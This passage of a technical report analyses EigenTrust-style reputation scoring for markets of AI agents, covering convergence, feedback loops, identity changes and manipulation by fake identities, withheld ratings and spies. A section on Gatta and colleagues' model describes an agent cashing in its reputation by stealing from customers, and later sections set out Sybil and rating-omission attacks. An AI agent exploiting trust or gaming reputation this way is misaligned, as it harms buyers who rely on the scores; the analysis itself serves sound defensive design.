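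TrustRank, proposed in 2004 by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen and described by Ipsen, fights web spam by shifting the restart distribution p towards reliable pages and away from suspect ones. A page's score rises or falls with its restart weight. Added up over all pages, the scores change by at most twice the share of restart weight that moves. Replacing one of three equally trusted agents moves a third of the weight, so it can change the scores by up to 2/3 in total. This gives whoever chooses the trusted agents a lot of power over the scores.

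Each buyer could instead choose which raters to count. ERC-8004 already allows this, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the services meant to help buyers choose, by scoring the raters, don't exist yet. Ramji and colleagues start from the buyer's own history and derive a provider's rating from the payment paths that connect the provider to the network the buyer already trusts. Fake identities far from that network then have little influence on the rating, but a buyer with no history has no starting point, and two buyers can get different ratings for the same provider.

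EigenTrust could offer the same choice with little computation. The series for t is linear in p, so if a buyer trusts two auditors equally, its scores are the average of the scores that each auditor would produce alone. A platform with twenty recognised auditors could run the iteration once for each auditor and let every buyer mix the results in its own proportions.

None of this gives a newcomer its first incoming trust link. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between AI agents, lets a new provider obtain one through a component called a TrustRoot. The design treats this link as a market entry cost, so an operator who creates extra identities can't get links for all of them for free. In EigenTrust, that cost would partly determine which agents can be reached by trust links from the pre-trusted agents in p.

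### Restarting from everyone's own profile

*TrustFlow*, by Volodymyr Seliuchenko, applies restart to the vector reputations of software agents without using a small pre-trusted set. Each reputation is an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Restart has a weight of 0.15 and pulls each agent's reputation towards an embedding of its own public content, weighted by engagement and quality. The other 85% comes from agents that have used its services. A "transfer operator" filters each sender's reputation by the topic of the interaction before passing it on, so a doctor's endorsement of a programmer carries little medical prestige. Another term adds outside evidence, such as standing on other platforms.

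An agent with a profile therefore has some reputation even if nobody has rated it. Someone still has to choose p by deciding how much weight to give engagement, quality and outside standing, and agents can influence p because they write their own profiles.

Seliuchenko proves convergence by contraction, provided that the transfer operator never increases the distance between two reputations. The proof sketch bounds each agent's error separately and wrongly assumes that the weights arriving at an agent sum to at most 1. The weights leaving each sender sum to 1, but a popular agent can receive far more than that. Adding the errors over all agents fixes the proof, as it did for EigenTrust, and the contraction factor is still 0.85 per round.

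The number of rounds is also wrong. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the paper's formula gives 57 rounds, but the figure printed beside it is "approximately 11". That figure is close to what the test runs on one small network took (8, 9 and 11 rounds for three versions), and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The scalar-gated operator breaks the theorem's condition because it can increase the distance between two reputations. It multiplies a sender's whole reputation by the cosine of the angle between that reputation and the topic, or by zero if the cosine is negative. Seliuchenko argues that multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't increase distances, but that assumes both reputations are multiplied by the same number, and here the number changes with the angle. For example, with the two-dimensional reputations (14, 10) and (17, 9) and a dealing entirely about the first topic, the operator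 increases the distance from 3.16 to 3.64. In the worst case the distance grows by a factor of 2/√3, or about 1.155, so the convergence argument works only for damping factors below √3/2, or about 0.866. The default of 0.85 is just below that limit, but it guarantees only that each round reduces the distance to at most 0.98 times its previous value, which raises the maximum number of rounds from 57 to 494.

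Unlike EigenTrust, TrustFlow can also subtract reputation when users flag an agent as harmful. With flags at a relative weight of 0.15, the guaranteed factor becomes

0.85 × (1 + 0.15) = 0.9775

which means up to 405 rounds for the same tolerance. At a damping factor of 0.85, a relative weight above about 0.18 would remove the guarantee altogether. In a trial, severe flags on two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60–66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged.

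### The test with fifty agents

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents, two of them malicious, in eight fields including medicine, law and finance. The agents had 70 interactions with known content and 612 with hidden content, which counted for less. Ten search queries each returned five agents. Seliuchenko measured success by the share of these 50 results that were agents in the right field, and four attacks barely changed that share.

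| Scenario | Places filled by the right field |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78% |
| Two finance agents boost each other and spam popular agents in other fields | 78% |
| Two medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% |
| A malicious agent passes reputation through a clean intermediary | 78% |
| Five finance agents boost each other in a loop | 80% |

The largest drop is two places out of 50. But the measure can't detect most of what an attacker would want. It counts a dishonest finance agent at the top of a finance search as a correct result, since the agent does work in finance. That may be why the five-agent loop appears to improve the system. A better sign is that the malicious pair ranked 39th and 42nd after making 148 spam calls. But such calls pass reputation to the agents called, so they were an inefficient way for the pair to promote itself.

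Seliuchenko also argues that the restart limits a group of fake agents' total reputation to what their own profiles and outside evidence supply. That holds only if nobody outside the group trusts any of its members. The ring in the earlier table received nothing from p and still collected 5.4% of the score from a 1% leak.

Some of the resistance may come from the ratings having almost no effect. The squared-gating operator multiplies each of the 384 components of a reputation by the square of the matching component of the topic. Those squares sum to 1, so they average 1/384, and very little reputation gets through. When Seliuchenko ran this operator without rescaling the vectors between rounds, it settled in four rounds, and the final reputations pointed in the same direction as the agents' own profiles, to three decimal places. Adding the 612 hidden dealings left its precision at 72%. With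 ratings this weak, neither attackers nor honest raters have much influence, and the result is close to EigenTrust with a = 1. Other operators let more through, and the best reached 88% precision on a denser network of 156 known dealings, or 98% when an agent's secondary field also counted. The paper gives no figure for ranking by profiles alone, so it is unclear how much of that precision came from the ratings.

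## When membership and ratings keep changing

In a live market, agents add ratings, join and leave while the iteration is still running. The convergence results for a single trust matrix no longer apply, because each round has a matrix of its own:

t(k+1) = C_k^T t(k)

There may be no final score vector to converge to. The scores can still be useful if they eventually stop depending on where the iteration started and stay close to the stationary vector of the current ratings, which changes as the ratings do.

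### Forgetting the starting scores

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010), in *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains*, call a sequence of matrices merging if the results from any two starting vectors become indistinguishable in the long run. The older name for this property is weak ergodicity. They show that a sequence can fail to merge even if every matrix in it is irreducible and aperiodic. This can happen when the sequence alternates between a random walk and the same walk run backwards.

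Four agents are enough for an example. An agent with two arrows splits its trust evenly.

- Odd rounds: A → B and C, B → C, C → A and D, D → A
- Even rounds: A → C and D, B → A, C → A and B, D → C

Under either pattern alone, the scores converge to 1/3 each for A and C and 1/6 each for B and D, whatever the starting scores. When the patterns alternate, the result depends on the starting scores. A and B pass their entire score to B and C in one round, and B and C pass it all back to A and B in the next. If A starts with the whole score, C and D have zero after every second round, while A and B approach 2/3 and 1/3. If C starts with the whole score, A and B have zero after every second round.

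Restart prevents this. The proof that it brings any two score vectors closer together applies to each round separately, so the matrix can change between rounds. After k rounds, the gap between two starting vectors is at most (1 − a)^k times its original size, even if the agents rewrite every rating between rounds.

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga give a more general condition. Suppose that in round k every rater gives at least a share ε_k of its trust to some common agent, who may change from round to round. The influence of the starting scores dies out if the ε_k add up to infinity. This matters to designers who plan to phase out the restart as the market matures. In a market with two closed groups, a restart weight of 1/k in round k, from the second round on, eventually erases any starting difference between the groups' total scores. A weight of 1/k² shrinks too quickly, so half the difference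 remains permanently.

Scores can stop depending on their starting values without converging. *Ergodic Theory of Inhomogeneous Quantum Processes* (2025) reserves the term strong ergodicity for sequences that also converge to one limit. EigenTrust scores generally won't converge while ratings keep changing. The opinions in Golub and Jackson's model behave differently because their update multiplies the matrices in the opposite order. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga note that in this order the highest value can only fall and the lowest can only rise, so once the differences vanish, the consensus lasts. A reputation score shouldn't become fixed like that, because it is meant to reflect new conduct.

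### Following a moving target

When ratings keep changing, the scores can stop depending on their starting values and still be far from those the current ratings would produce if they stayed fixed. In an example from Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga, ten agents stand in a line and trust only their neighbours, except that the agent at the left end also trusts itself. Strong links, where each neighbour gives the other 2/3 of its trust, alternate with weak links of 1/3. The agent at the right end has only one neighbour and gives it everything. These links make up one matrix, and a second matrix swaps the strong and weak links. Each matrix by itself gives nine agents equal scores and the tenth a somewhat lower one. If the matrices alternate every round, one agent ends up with about three quarters of the total after every second round.

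With restart, we can bound such errors. Let t be the stationary vector for the old ratings C, and u the one for the new ratings C'. Subtracting one stationary equation from the other gives

u − t = (1 − a) C'^T (u − t) + (1 − a) (C' − C)^T t

The first term on the right is at most 1 − a times the size of u − t. Moving it to the left and dividing by a gives

sum_j |u_j − t_j| ≤ ((1 − a)/a) × sum_i t_i (sum_j |c'_ij − c_ij|)

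The inner sum is the change in one rater's row, and each row counts in proportion to the rater's score. At a = 0.15, the factor in front is 5.7. A row can change by at most 2, so an agent with a score of 0.00002 can move the target by at most about 0.0002 by revising its ratings. An agent with a score of 0.05 could move it by as much as 0.57. Ng, Zheng and Jordan (2001), in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, proved a similar bound for PageRank, based on the combined score of the pages whose links change.

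The scores can change by almost as much as the bound allows. In the earlier network of two closed groups, with p spread evenly, they changed by 0.036 in total when Y gave X one per cent of its trust, and the bound is 0.038. Without restart, the same change moved the scores by 2/3, and no bound of this form exists.

Now suppose the target moves by at most d between updates, and the system runs one round per update, starting from its previous scores. If the error was e, the target's move can raise it to e + d, and the round then multiplies it by at most 1 − a. In the long run the error can be no larger than the e that solves

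e = (1 − a)(e + d)

which is (1 − a)d/a, or 5.7d at a = 0.15. With m rounds per update, (1 − a)^m replaces 1 − a in the equation.

| Restart weight | 1 round per update | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19d | 3.4d | 1.5d |
| 0.15 | 5.7d | 0.80d | 0.25d |
| 0.5 | 1.0d | 0.03d | 0.001d |

Suppose that between updates, agents who together hold 2% of the total score each shift a tenth of their trust to someone else. Each of their rows changes by 0.2, so the target moves by at most 0.023. If each update starts from the previous scores, one round per update keeps the total error below 0.13, and ten rounds keep it below 0.006. Ten rounds from the pre-trusted distribution, where Kamvar and colleagues start, guarantee only an error below 0.4.

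These errors are totals over all agents, and a small total can still hide a change in the order of two close candidates.

### When scores influence the ratings

This section has so far assumed that the target moves independently of the scores. In a market, participants with high scores get more business, which brings them more ratings and raises their scores further. The scores that the iteration produces therefore change the target it is meant to reach.

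Scores still converge when feedback is weak enough. Suppose a total change of x in the scores changes each rater's row by at most Lx. By the same contraction argument as before, a round multiplies the gap between two score vectors by at most (1 − a)(1 + L). This is below 1 only if L is less than a/(1 − a), or 0.18 at a = 0.15. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar condition for their version of EigenTrust, in which the pre-trusted distribution p depends on scores. If L instead measures how strongly p responds to scores, the factor is (1 − a) + aL, which is below 1 whenever L is.

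L easily exceeds 0.18 when buyers follow scores. For example, suppose a buyer splits its trust between two suppliers in proportion to their scores, which are 0.01 each. Moving 0.001 from one supplier's score to the other's is a total change of 0.002, but it shifts the buyer's split from 50:50 to 55:45, a row change of 0.1, so L is 50. A buyer who always picks the top score is even more sensitive, because a tiny score change can reverse the suppliers' order and redirect all its business.

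This sensitivity is why a different peer came to dominate in each run of the 2003 load test by Kamvar and colleagues, although all twenty peers were honest. This can happen even when each run's trust matrix has a unique stationary vector that the iteration finds quickly, because the matrix itself depends on which peers happened to get the early orders.

In a simple model, two equally good suppliers start with one good rating each, and each order a supplier wins earns it another. Scores are proportional to the number of good ratings, as they are when both sides of every relationship report the same count. If buyers always choose the supplier with the higher score, a coin toss decides the first order and the winner gets every later one.

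If they choose in proportion to scores, the model is the one mathematicians call Pólya's urn. The probability that a supplier wins k of the first n orders, in any particular sequence, is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 99 orders, a supplier is as likely to have won none as to have won 50. Each supplier's share eventually settles, but on a random value. With twenty suppliers, the largest would on average end up with 18% of the business instead of an even 5%. In the 2003 test, the busiest peer had only 8% under the probabilistic rule, but Kamvar and colleagues measured this after only 20 query cycles, and the files a peer held also limited which requests it could win.

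The 10% chance reserved for peers with a score of zero doesn't correct an early lead among peers who already have ratings. Giving 10% of all orders to a supplier picked at random would eventually correct it, but in the two-supplier model, the number of orders has to grow about a thousandfold for the expected lead to halve. If the suppliers are equally good, the one that falls behind is merely unlucky, but the same process can keep a mediocre supplier that arrived early ahead of a better one.

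Feedback can also work in the other direction if a popular supplier becomes overloaded, earns bad ratings and loses its customers to the next one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, warns of tasks passing back and forth between marginally qualified agents. It suggests waiting periods before an agent can bid again, fees that rise with frequent reassignment, and damping of reputation updates. Damping would slow the swings, but by the tracking argument it would also make scores lag further behind real changes in conduct.

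### Arrivals, departures and shed identities

An unrated newcomer outside the pre-trusted set scores zero, so its ratings carry no weight and the other scores don't change. A departure can have a larger effect, because everyone who trusted the departing agent now divides that trust among others. When an agent j outside the pre-trusted set leaves, the target moves by at most 2t_j/a. Losing such an agent with 1% of the score could therefore change the scores by up to 0.13 in total.

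Kamvar and colleagues deliberately started newcomers at zero so that a peer with a bad reputation would not benefit from coming back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the drawbacks of this policy in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. They found that when new identities are easy to create, cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, but honest newcomers then receive the same treatment.

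Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other arrangement does significantly better in their model. Members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs, and they have finite lives, can change identity, and have a small chance of making mistakes. The result doesn't cover markets that can tie a new identity to an old one or charge for entry.

Under EigenTrust, a supplier that has cheated a buyer can still gain by changing its name, even though newcomers start with the lowest possible score. The buyer's raw count includes the old bad dealings, so a supplier that has cheated one buyer 900 times needs 901 good dealings with that buyer before the buyer's trust in it rises above zero. Under a new name it needs only one, and it can get that first order through the 10% chance given to peers with a score of zero.

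Zhang and colleagues try to reduce newcomers' disadvantage by using evidence from other topics and the money an agent has staked. In their simulation, honest agents new to a topic started with an average score of 0.0146, compared with 0.0019 when EigenTrust was run separately for each topic. This helps agents that already have a record elsewhere or money to stake.

AI agents add a further difficulty, because the owner or model behind a name can change. A copy of a reliable agent may behave identically to the original and still start at zero. If the owner sells the original, or replaces its model with a cheaper one, the name keeps its whole score. If ratings are lifetime counts of good dealings minus bad ones, they may never reflect the change. Suppose a buyer has recorded 500 good dealings with a supplier, and after a change of model half of the supplier's work is faulty. Each new good dealing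 cancels a bad one, so the count stays at about 500 indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues propose an identity that records such changes. It combines cryptographic fingerprints of the agent's program and configuration, including the model's weights and prompts, with the identity of the responsible user. Each update adds an entry to a chain of versions. In a prototype, proving that an agent had run under its registered configuration took about 40 seconds to three minutes, depending mainly on how much data the proof covered. Checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. A buyer could see that the model had changed, but someone would still have to decide how much of the old version's reputation should carry over to the new one.

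### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even if its owner and underlying model never change, an agent may decide that it would gain more by exploiting its reputation than by preserving it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model that decision in *Tempting the Agent*. An agent's reputation has a level F, which measures how well customers rate it, and a maturity M, which measures how much recent evidence supports the rating. Both lie between 0 and 1, and together they determine the volume of business v(F, M) that customers entrust to the agent.

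In each period, an honest agent chooses a quality of service q and earns a fee f per unit of volume, minus the cost of that quality. Its reputation then changes to

F' = (1 − λ)F + λ s(q)

M' = (1 − ρ)M + ρ σ(F, M)

where s(q) is the feedback that quality q earns and σ is the evidence generated by current activity. Small values of λ and ρ mean that reputation changes slowly. Alternatively, the agent can steal a share θ of the volume entrusted to it, pay a fixed cost of recovery, and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A discount factor β measures how much next period's income counts today. The market may also require a stake, a deposit equal to a share κ of volume, which a cheat forfeits. Locking up that money costs an honest agent r per unit.

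Gatta and colleagues prove that a better reputation never lowers the agent's lifetime value, so it always has something to lose. But reputation also increases what the agent can steal. When reputation changes very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + rκ > 0

and shrinks if the left side is negative. Without a stake, the condition comes down to whether θ is greater than f/(1 − β), that is, whether a single theft brings in more than the fees from the same volume for ever.

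In most of the paper's numerical examples, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. With β = 0.9 and no stake, one theft is worth 0.7 per unit of volume and the fees are worth 0.6, so the temptation to steal rises with reputation. With the paper's other default values, its formula for the slow limit implies that agents handling more than about 45% of the maximum volume will cheat, while smaller ones stay honest. A buyer who always chose the agent with the highest reputation would then choose one that was about to steal. At β = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, so the temptation falls as reputation rises.

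If locking up money costs 3% per period, a stake of about 8% of volume would be enough to stop the cheating at β = 0.9. But if r is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with high volumes, although in the slow limit it never makes an honest agent cheat as long as r stays below the fee. Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake reduces the quality they choose to supply. A higher reputation level also reduces quality, because these agents have less left to gain, while greater maturity raises it.

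The paper also finds that theft is generally profitable in fewer situations if the agent must then start again under a new identity than if it can keep its old one with a lower rating. This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick, because a new identity is a punishment only when the market forces it on the cheat. An agent free to choose would take whichever option left it better off, so easily obtained new identities limit how severe any punishment can be.

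The formula for the slow limit compares stealing with honest work of zero quality, because zero is the best quality for an honest agent if effort never affects reputation. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that the formula is accurate for very small λ and ρ but becomes less reliable as they grow. The model also has only one agent and no random or false ratings. It gives an agent without a record no business, whereas EigenTrust's 10% rule gives newcomers some. That rule would make theft more attractive, because an agent would lose less by starting again.

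### Letting old ratings fade

The model suggests a reason to give recent conduct more weight. If a cheat keeps its identity and λ is 0.01, one theft lowers its reputation only from 0.9 to 0.891. Online markets have long discounted older conduct in some way. According to Kamvar and colleagues, eBay in 2003 added up only the ratings from the last six months.

Suppose a buyer multiplies its count for a supplier by 0.98 before recording each new dealing. Over a long honest record, the count levels off at 50. If the supplier then starts to fail every time, its count reaches zero after 35 dealings, whereas an undiscounted count of 500 would take 500 dealings to reach zero. If half the supplier's work becomes faulty, the discounted count drifts towards zero, while an undiscounted count would stay about the same.

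Forgetting old dealings leaves the buyer with less evidence, since these weights carry only about as much information as 99 equally weighted dealings. For a supplier that satisfies 95% of its customers, the typical error in estimating that rate is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 after 1,000 equally weighted dealings. Each new rating also has more influence on the buyer's row, so the target moves more between updates even when nobody's conduct has changed. Forgetting also helps cheats. If counts fade by 2% a day, the supplier that cheated 900 times can wait 337 days, after which a single good dealing outweighs what is left.

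Fading ratings by age does not reduce an inactive rater's influence in EigenTrust if all of its counts shrink by the same percentage, because normalisation cancels the change. Ratings from a buyer that made its last purchase two years ago would still carry full weight. A fixed window, which drops ratings past a set age, avoids this because the buyer's row eventually becomes empty and its trust goes to the pre-trusted agents. But the change is abrupt, and an expired rating may have been the only path for trust to flow from the pre-trusted agents to an honest supplier, whose score would then drop to zero.

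A smoother method adds a small constant count for the pre-trusted agents to every row. With a constant of 5, a buyer whose other counts total 50 gives the pre-trusted agents 9% of its trust. When those other counts have faded to 25, the pre-trusted share is 17%, and it keeps rising until the buyer deals with someone again. The supplier with only one incoming link then loses its score gradually and has time to find another customer.

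## When agents choose their ratings to gain

In EigenTrust, each agent fills in its own row of the trust matrix, so agents control part of the calculation that scores them. In the original three-agent example, agent C had four good dealings with each of the others and split its trust evenly between A and B. If C instead reports nothing about B and gives all its trust to A, C's stationary score rises from 0.222 to 0.25 and B's falls from 0.333 to 0.25, even though neither has served anyone better or worse.

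The omission also stops the scores from settling. It produces the same trust matrix as the mutual quarrel between B and C, and that matrix has a period of 2. C had no interest in causing this side effect.

A has a similar incentive. If it drops C and trusts only B, its score rises from 4/9 to 1/2, the most any agent can have without rating itself. C then has no incoming trust and scores zero, so this time the graph is no longer irreducible.

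A false complaint leaves a record that its target can dispute, but it is much harder to prove that a buyer withheld a rating on purpose, because many honest buyers never leave one.

### Why leaving someone out pays

An agent's score is one divided by the average number of steps a random walker takes to return to it. The agent's own ratings affect only the first step of that trip. If h_j is the average number of steps from agent j to agent i, then

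1/t_i = 1 + sum_j c_ij h_j

The values of h_j don't depend on i's ratings, because the trip ends when the walker reaches i. The walker takes an average of three steps to reach C from A and four from B, because from B it has to go through A first.

| Whom C rates | Average return to C | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally (its true experience) | 4.5 steps | 0.222 |
| Only A | 4 steps | 0.250 |
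| Only B | 5 steps | 0.200 |

The sum is a weighted average of the h_j, so an agent does best by giving all its trust to the agent with the lowest value. The walker returns soonest from there, and the formula doesn't include the quality of that agent's work.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes the same incentive for web pages under PageRank. To raise its own score, a page should link only to pages from which the random surfer will soon return, ideally a single partner that links straight back.

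### What restart does to the incentive

If A is pre-trusted and a = 0.15, the scores converge again, but C still gains from leaving B out. Its score rises from 0.209 to 0.230. A theorem from Hopcroft and Sheldon shows why. In this report's notation it becomes

t_j = a r_j / (1 − q_j)

Here r_j is the probability that a walker who has just restarted reaches j before the next restart, and q_j is the probability that a walker who leaves j returns before the next restart. The formula comes from counting visits to j. Restarts make up a fraction a of all steps, a fraction r_j of the resulting walks reach j, and each of those visits j an average of 1/(1 − q_j) times.

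Agent j's ratings have no effect on r_j, because the walker uses them only after it has reached j, but they do affect q_j. For example, C's r is 0.665 whatever it reports, while dropping B from its ratings raises its q from 0.52 to 0.57.

Without self-ratings, a return takes at least two steps, so q_j can't exceed (1 − a)². An agent can therefore multiply its score by at most 1/(1 − (1 − a)²), which is about 10 at a = 0.05, 3.6 at a = 0.15 and 1.3 at a = 0.5. Reaching the maximum requires a partner that returns all the trust it receives, which a fake identity will do but few honest agents would.

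| Ratings, with A pre-trusted and a = 0.15 | A | B | C | C's fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports truthfully | 0.492 | 0.298 | 0.209 | |
| C rates only A | 0.541 | 0.230 | 0.230 | |
| C and one fake identity rate only each other | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.360 | 0.306 |

With a single fake, C goes from last place to first, ahead of even the pre-trusted agent. A buyer who always picks the highest score would send every order to C.

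Adding more fakes would not increase the total. Once the walker reaches C, it stays among C's identities until the next restart, so together they score exactly r_C, or 0.665. An honest agent scores at least a·r_j, so fakes that receive no restart weight and no outside trust can multiply an operator's total score by at most 1/a, or 6.7 at a = 0.15.

### Counting only the first arrival

Since agents can manipulate q_j but not r_j, Hopcroft and Sheldon propose using r_j as the reputation. They call this hitting time, after the time a walker takes to reach an agent from a restart. C's reputation is then 0.665 whether it reports truthfully, drops B or creates a thousand fakes.

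C can still damage others. Under truthful reports, B's reputation is 0.739, partly because some walkers reach B through C. If C stops rating B, B falls to 0.665 and ties with C. If C instead sends all its trust to a fake, those walkers never reach B. B's reputation then falls to 0.425, and C again overtakes it, this time without gaining anything itself.

Hopcroft and Sheldon prove limits on this kind of sabotage. By changing its own ratings, an agent can't overtake anyone who is at least twice as reputable. It can catch up with at most 1/(aγ) agents whose reputation is at least 1 + γ times its own. At a = 0.15, it can catch at most 13 agents who are 50% or more ahead.

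Protection against fakes depends on where walks restart. If an operator's fakes receive a share ρ of the restart weight, the operator can raise its reputation from r to (1 − ρ)r + ρ. If walks restart only at pre-trusted agents, ρ is zero and the fakes don't help. If every identity gets an equal share and the operator's fakes make up half of them, a reputation of 0.1 can become 0.55.

Hitting time takes more computation than EigenTrust scores. Hopcroft and Sheldon calculate the ordinary scores first and then estimate each agent's q_j by simulating walks. About 70,000 simulated steps per agent are enough, by their bound, to estimate 1 − q_j to within 10% with 99% probability at a = 0.15. A market of 50,000 agents would need about 3.5 billion steps, which is practical once a day but not after every one-cent sale.

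### Why no symmetric rule is safe from fakes

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of reputation formulas with no trusted starting point can't prevent manipulation through Sybil identities. Sybil identities are multiple identities controlled by one party.

A reputation function takes a trust graph and returns a score for each agent. It is symmetric if swapping the agents' names merely swaps their scores, so that an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph. EigenTrust without pre-trusted agents, starting from equal scores, is symmetric. A function is sybilproof in rank if no agent can use fake identities to catch up with or overtake someone who was ahead of it. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric function has this property. (The theorem has to exclude functions that give everyone the same score in every graph, since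 these leave nobody to overtake.)

To see why, suppose C creates fakes called A′, B′ and C′ and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The graph now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function scores agents only by their position in the graph, so it must give A and A′ the same score. C, who ranked last, now owns an identity that ties with the leader. In EigenTrust with equal starting scores, A and A′ would each have 2/9, although no real agent has ever dealt with A′.

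The attack needs as many fakes as there are agents to copy, but an operator can succeed with fewer. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if each attacker may add only one identity. The slides also give a result about false ratings without fakes. A function is monotonic if receiving an additional rating never lowers an agent's rank. No function that is both symmetric and monotonic can stop every agent from improving its rank by misreporting. C's silence about B is an example of the misreporting that such functions can't rule out.

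### Whether pre-trusted agents get round the theorem

Naming pre-trusted agents makes EigenTrust asymmetric. If A is pre-trusted and swaps names with B, the restarts go to a different position in the graph and the scores change. The theorem therefore no longer applies. The copying attack fails because no chain of trust leads from the pre-trusted agents to A′, so A′ scores zero.

A rule that the theorem doesn't cover can still be attacked. C's attack with one fake worked even though A was pre-trusted, because A already trusted C. The pre-trusted set stops operators that nobody trusts and limits the others to the total r_j, but those others can still rearrange the ranking.

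Seuken and Parkes proved a separate theorem for scores calculated from one agent's point of view. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) restates the proof. Suppose a buyer trusts j, and an honest stranger k does some work for j. If the buyer believes j's report of that work, k gets a positive score. Now suppose j instead creates a fake agent, s, and reports that s did the same work. The buyer sees the same graph as before except for the names, so s must get the score that k would have had. Any rule that lets a trusted agent introduce an honest newcomer therefore also lets it introduce a fake.

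Seuken and Parkes concluded that attackers could get unlimited benefit for no work. Stannat and colleagues object that j first had to do real work to earn the buyer's trust, and report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with this correction. Stannat and colleagues consider a system acceptable if an attacker can extract at most a fixed multiple of what it has contributed.

By that standard, a limit on scores isn't enough. Stannat and colleagues point out that PageRank scores personalised to one agent can never exceed 1, so no attack can raise them without limit. But an attacker can still use one fake identity to obtain far more work than it has contributed, because each order goes to the candidate with the best score, and that candidate keeps its score after the transaction.

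### Scores based on flows and paths

Cheng and Friedman also described asymmetric rules that do resist fake identities. One treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. An agent's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from a chosen agent, called the seed.

In the three-agent example, A has a raw count of 10 for B and 10 for C, and C has a raw count of 4 for B. With A as the seed, the flow to C is 10 and the flow to B is 14, since 10 units arrive directly and 4 go through C. If C creates a fake agent and gives it a count of a billion, the fake scores only 10 because no more than 10 units reach C, so guarding against exaggeration doesn't require normalising ratings.

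Loiseau's slides state that maximum flow is not sybilproof in rank but is sybilproof in value, meaning that no fake can score more than its operator did. Stannat and colleagues state that it is sybilproof in both senses. The example supports the slides if an attacker may also change its own ratings, as the definition of a Sybil attack normally allows. When C stops rating B, B's flow drops from 14 to 10, which ties it with C. If A had had one more good dealing with C, C would be ahead by 11 to 10.

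Stannat and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that an agent can gain by creating more fakes even if no single fake scores higher. C could create 100 identities and give each a count of 10. Each would then score 10, because the rule computes each flow separately. A buyer who chooses at random among suppliers with that score would nearly always end up with C.

Loiseau's slides list one rule, PathRank, as safe against both fakes and false ratings. Rules of this type rank agents by the shortest path of trust from the seed, where a stronger rating counts as a shorter step. An agent can lengthen another agent's path only if it is on that path. It is then closer to the seed and already ranks higher, so it can't overtake anyone by withholding a rating. But the rule shares MaxTrust's drawback of ignoring corroboration.

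Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, suggests that this is part of a general pattern in which rules that leave less room for manipulation tend to be less informative. Tang built hybrids of two rules, such as PageRank with maximum flow or hitting time with shortest paths, that let a designer trade informativeness against resistance to manipulation by adjusting a single weight.

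Many real systems avoid the choice by keeping their formula secret. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares this with cryptography before it had formal proofs of security, and proposes a reputation system proven correct under extremely pessimistic assumptions. EigenTrust's designers published their formula but hoped to keep the pre-trusted peers anonymous, a milder form of the same approach.

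### The attacks simulated in 2003

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust against attackers who wanted to spread bad files. Their standard network had 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious ones. To favor the attackers, they had each malicious peer connect to the ten best-connected peers when it joined, and let it answer a large share of the popular queries. They also had good peers serve a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

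In the simplest attack, malicious peers acted alone, always served bad files and gave good ratings to others that did the same. Even when they made up most of the network, only about 10% of downloads were bad. Kamvar and colleagues attributed most of these to honest mistakes, though the 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero probably contributed.

In the next attack, the malicious peers formed a ring in which each peer rated only the following one positively. The ring is a closed group whose period equals its number of members. With 40% of peers in the ring, about 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose their sources at random, and about 10% were bad when they used EigenTrust.

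The test conditions favoured restart. Ring members never served a good file, so honest peers had no reason to rate them well, and the leak of honest trust in the ring-share formula was close to zero. The experiment shows that restart removes the score a ring would otherwise hold just by being closed, but it didn't test rings with real customers.

The third attack came closer to that. A ring of 20 malicious peers, in a network with 53 good ones, served good files some of the time. The ring did the most damage when half its files were good, and 28% of all downloads were bad. Each bad dealing cancels a good one, so the count for a peer that is honest half the time hovers around zero and is often positive. If the peer is honest more often than that, its count keeps growing. A supplier that cheats on 40 of every 100 orders still gains 20 points, while one that fails on 5 gains 90.

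Kamvar and colleagues argued that this strategy was unattractive because attackers had to host good files. Once more than about 20% of their files were good, raising that share required more extra good uploads than it produced extra bad downloads. This reasoning applies to vandals, for whom every good file is a burden, but not to a commercial supplier, who also earns money on honest sales.

### Spies

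In the most efficient attack, some malicious peers, called spies, served only good files and gave all their trust to accomplices who served only bad ones. With 400 to 500 good uploads, the group achieved about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the partly honest attackers with the same number of good uploads.

EigenTrust assumes that good suppliers are also honest raters, so it cannot detect a spy. A spy's score depends on how others rate its files, which are fine, and not on how its own recommendations turn out. If the accomplices keep all their trust among themselves, their total score is (1 − a)/a times the spies' total score, or 5.7 times at a = 0.15.

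Kamvar and colleagues write that in this test, 40 malicious peers without spies caused almost as many bad downloads as most of the mixed groups, while making only about 100 good uploads. This is hard to interpret because peers of that type were supposed never to serve good files. If the figure is right, the spies added little to the total damage, and their advantage was mainly over attackers who mixed good and bad files themselves.

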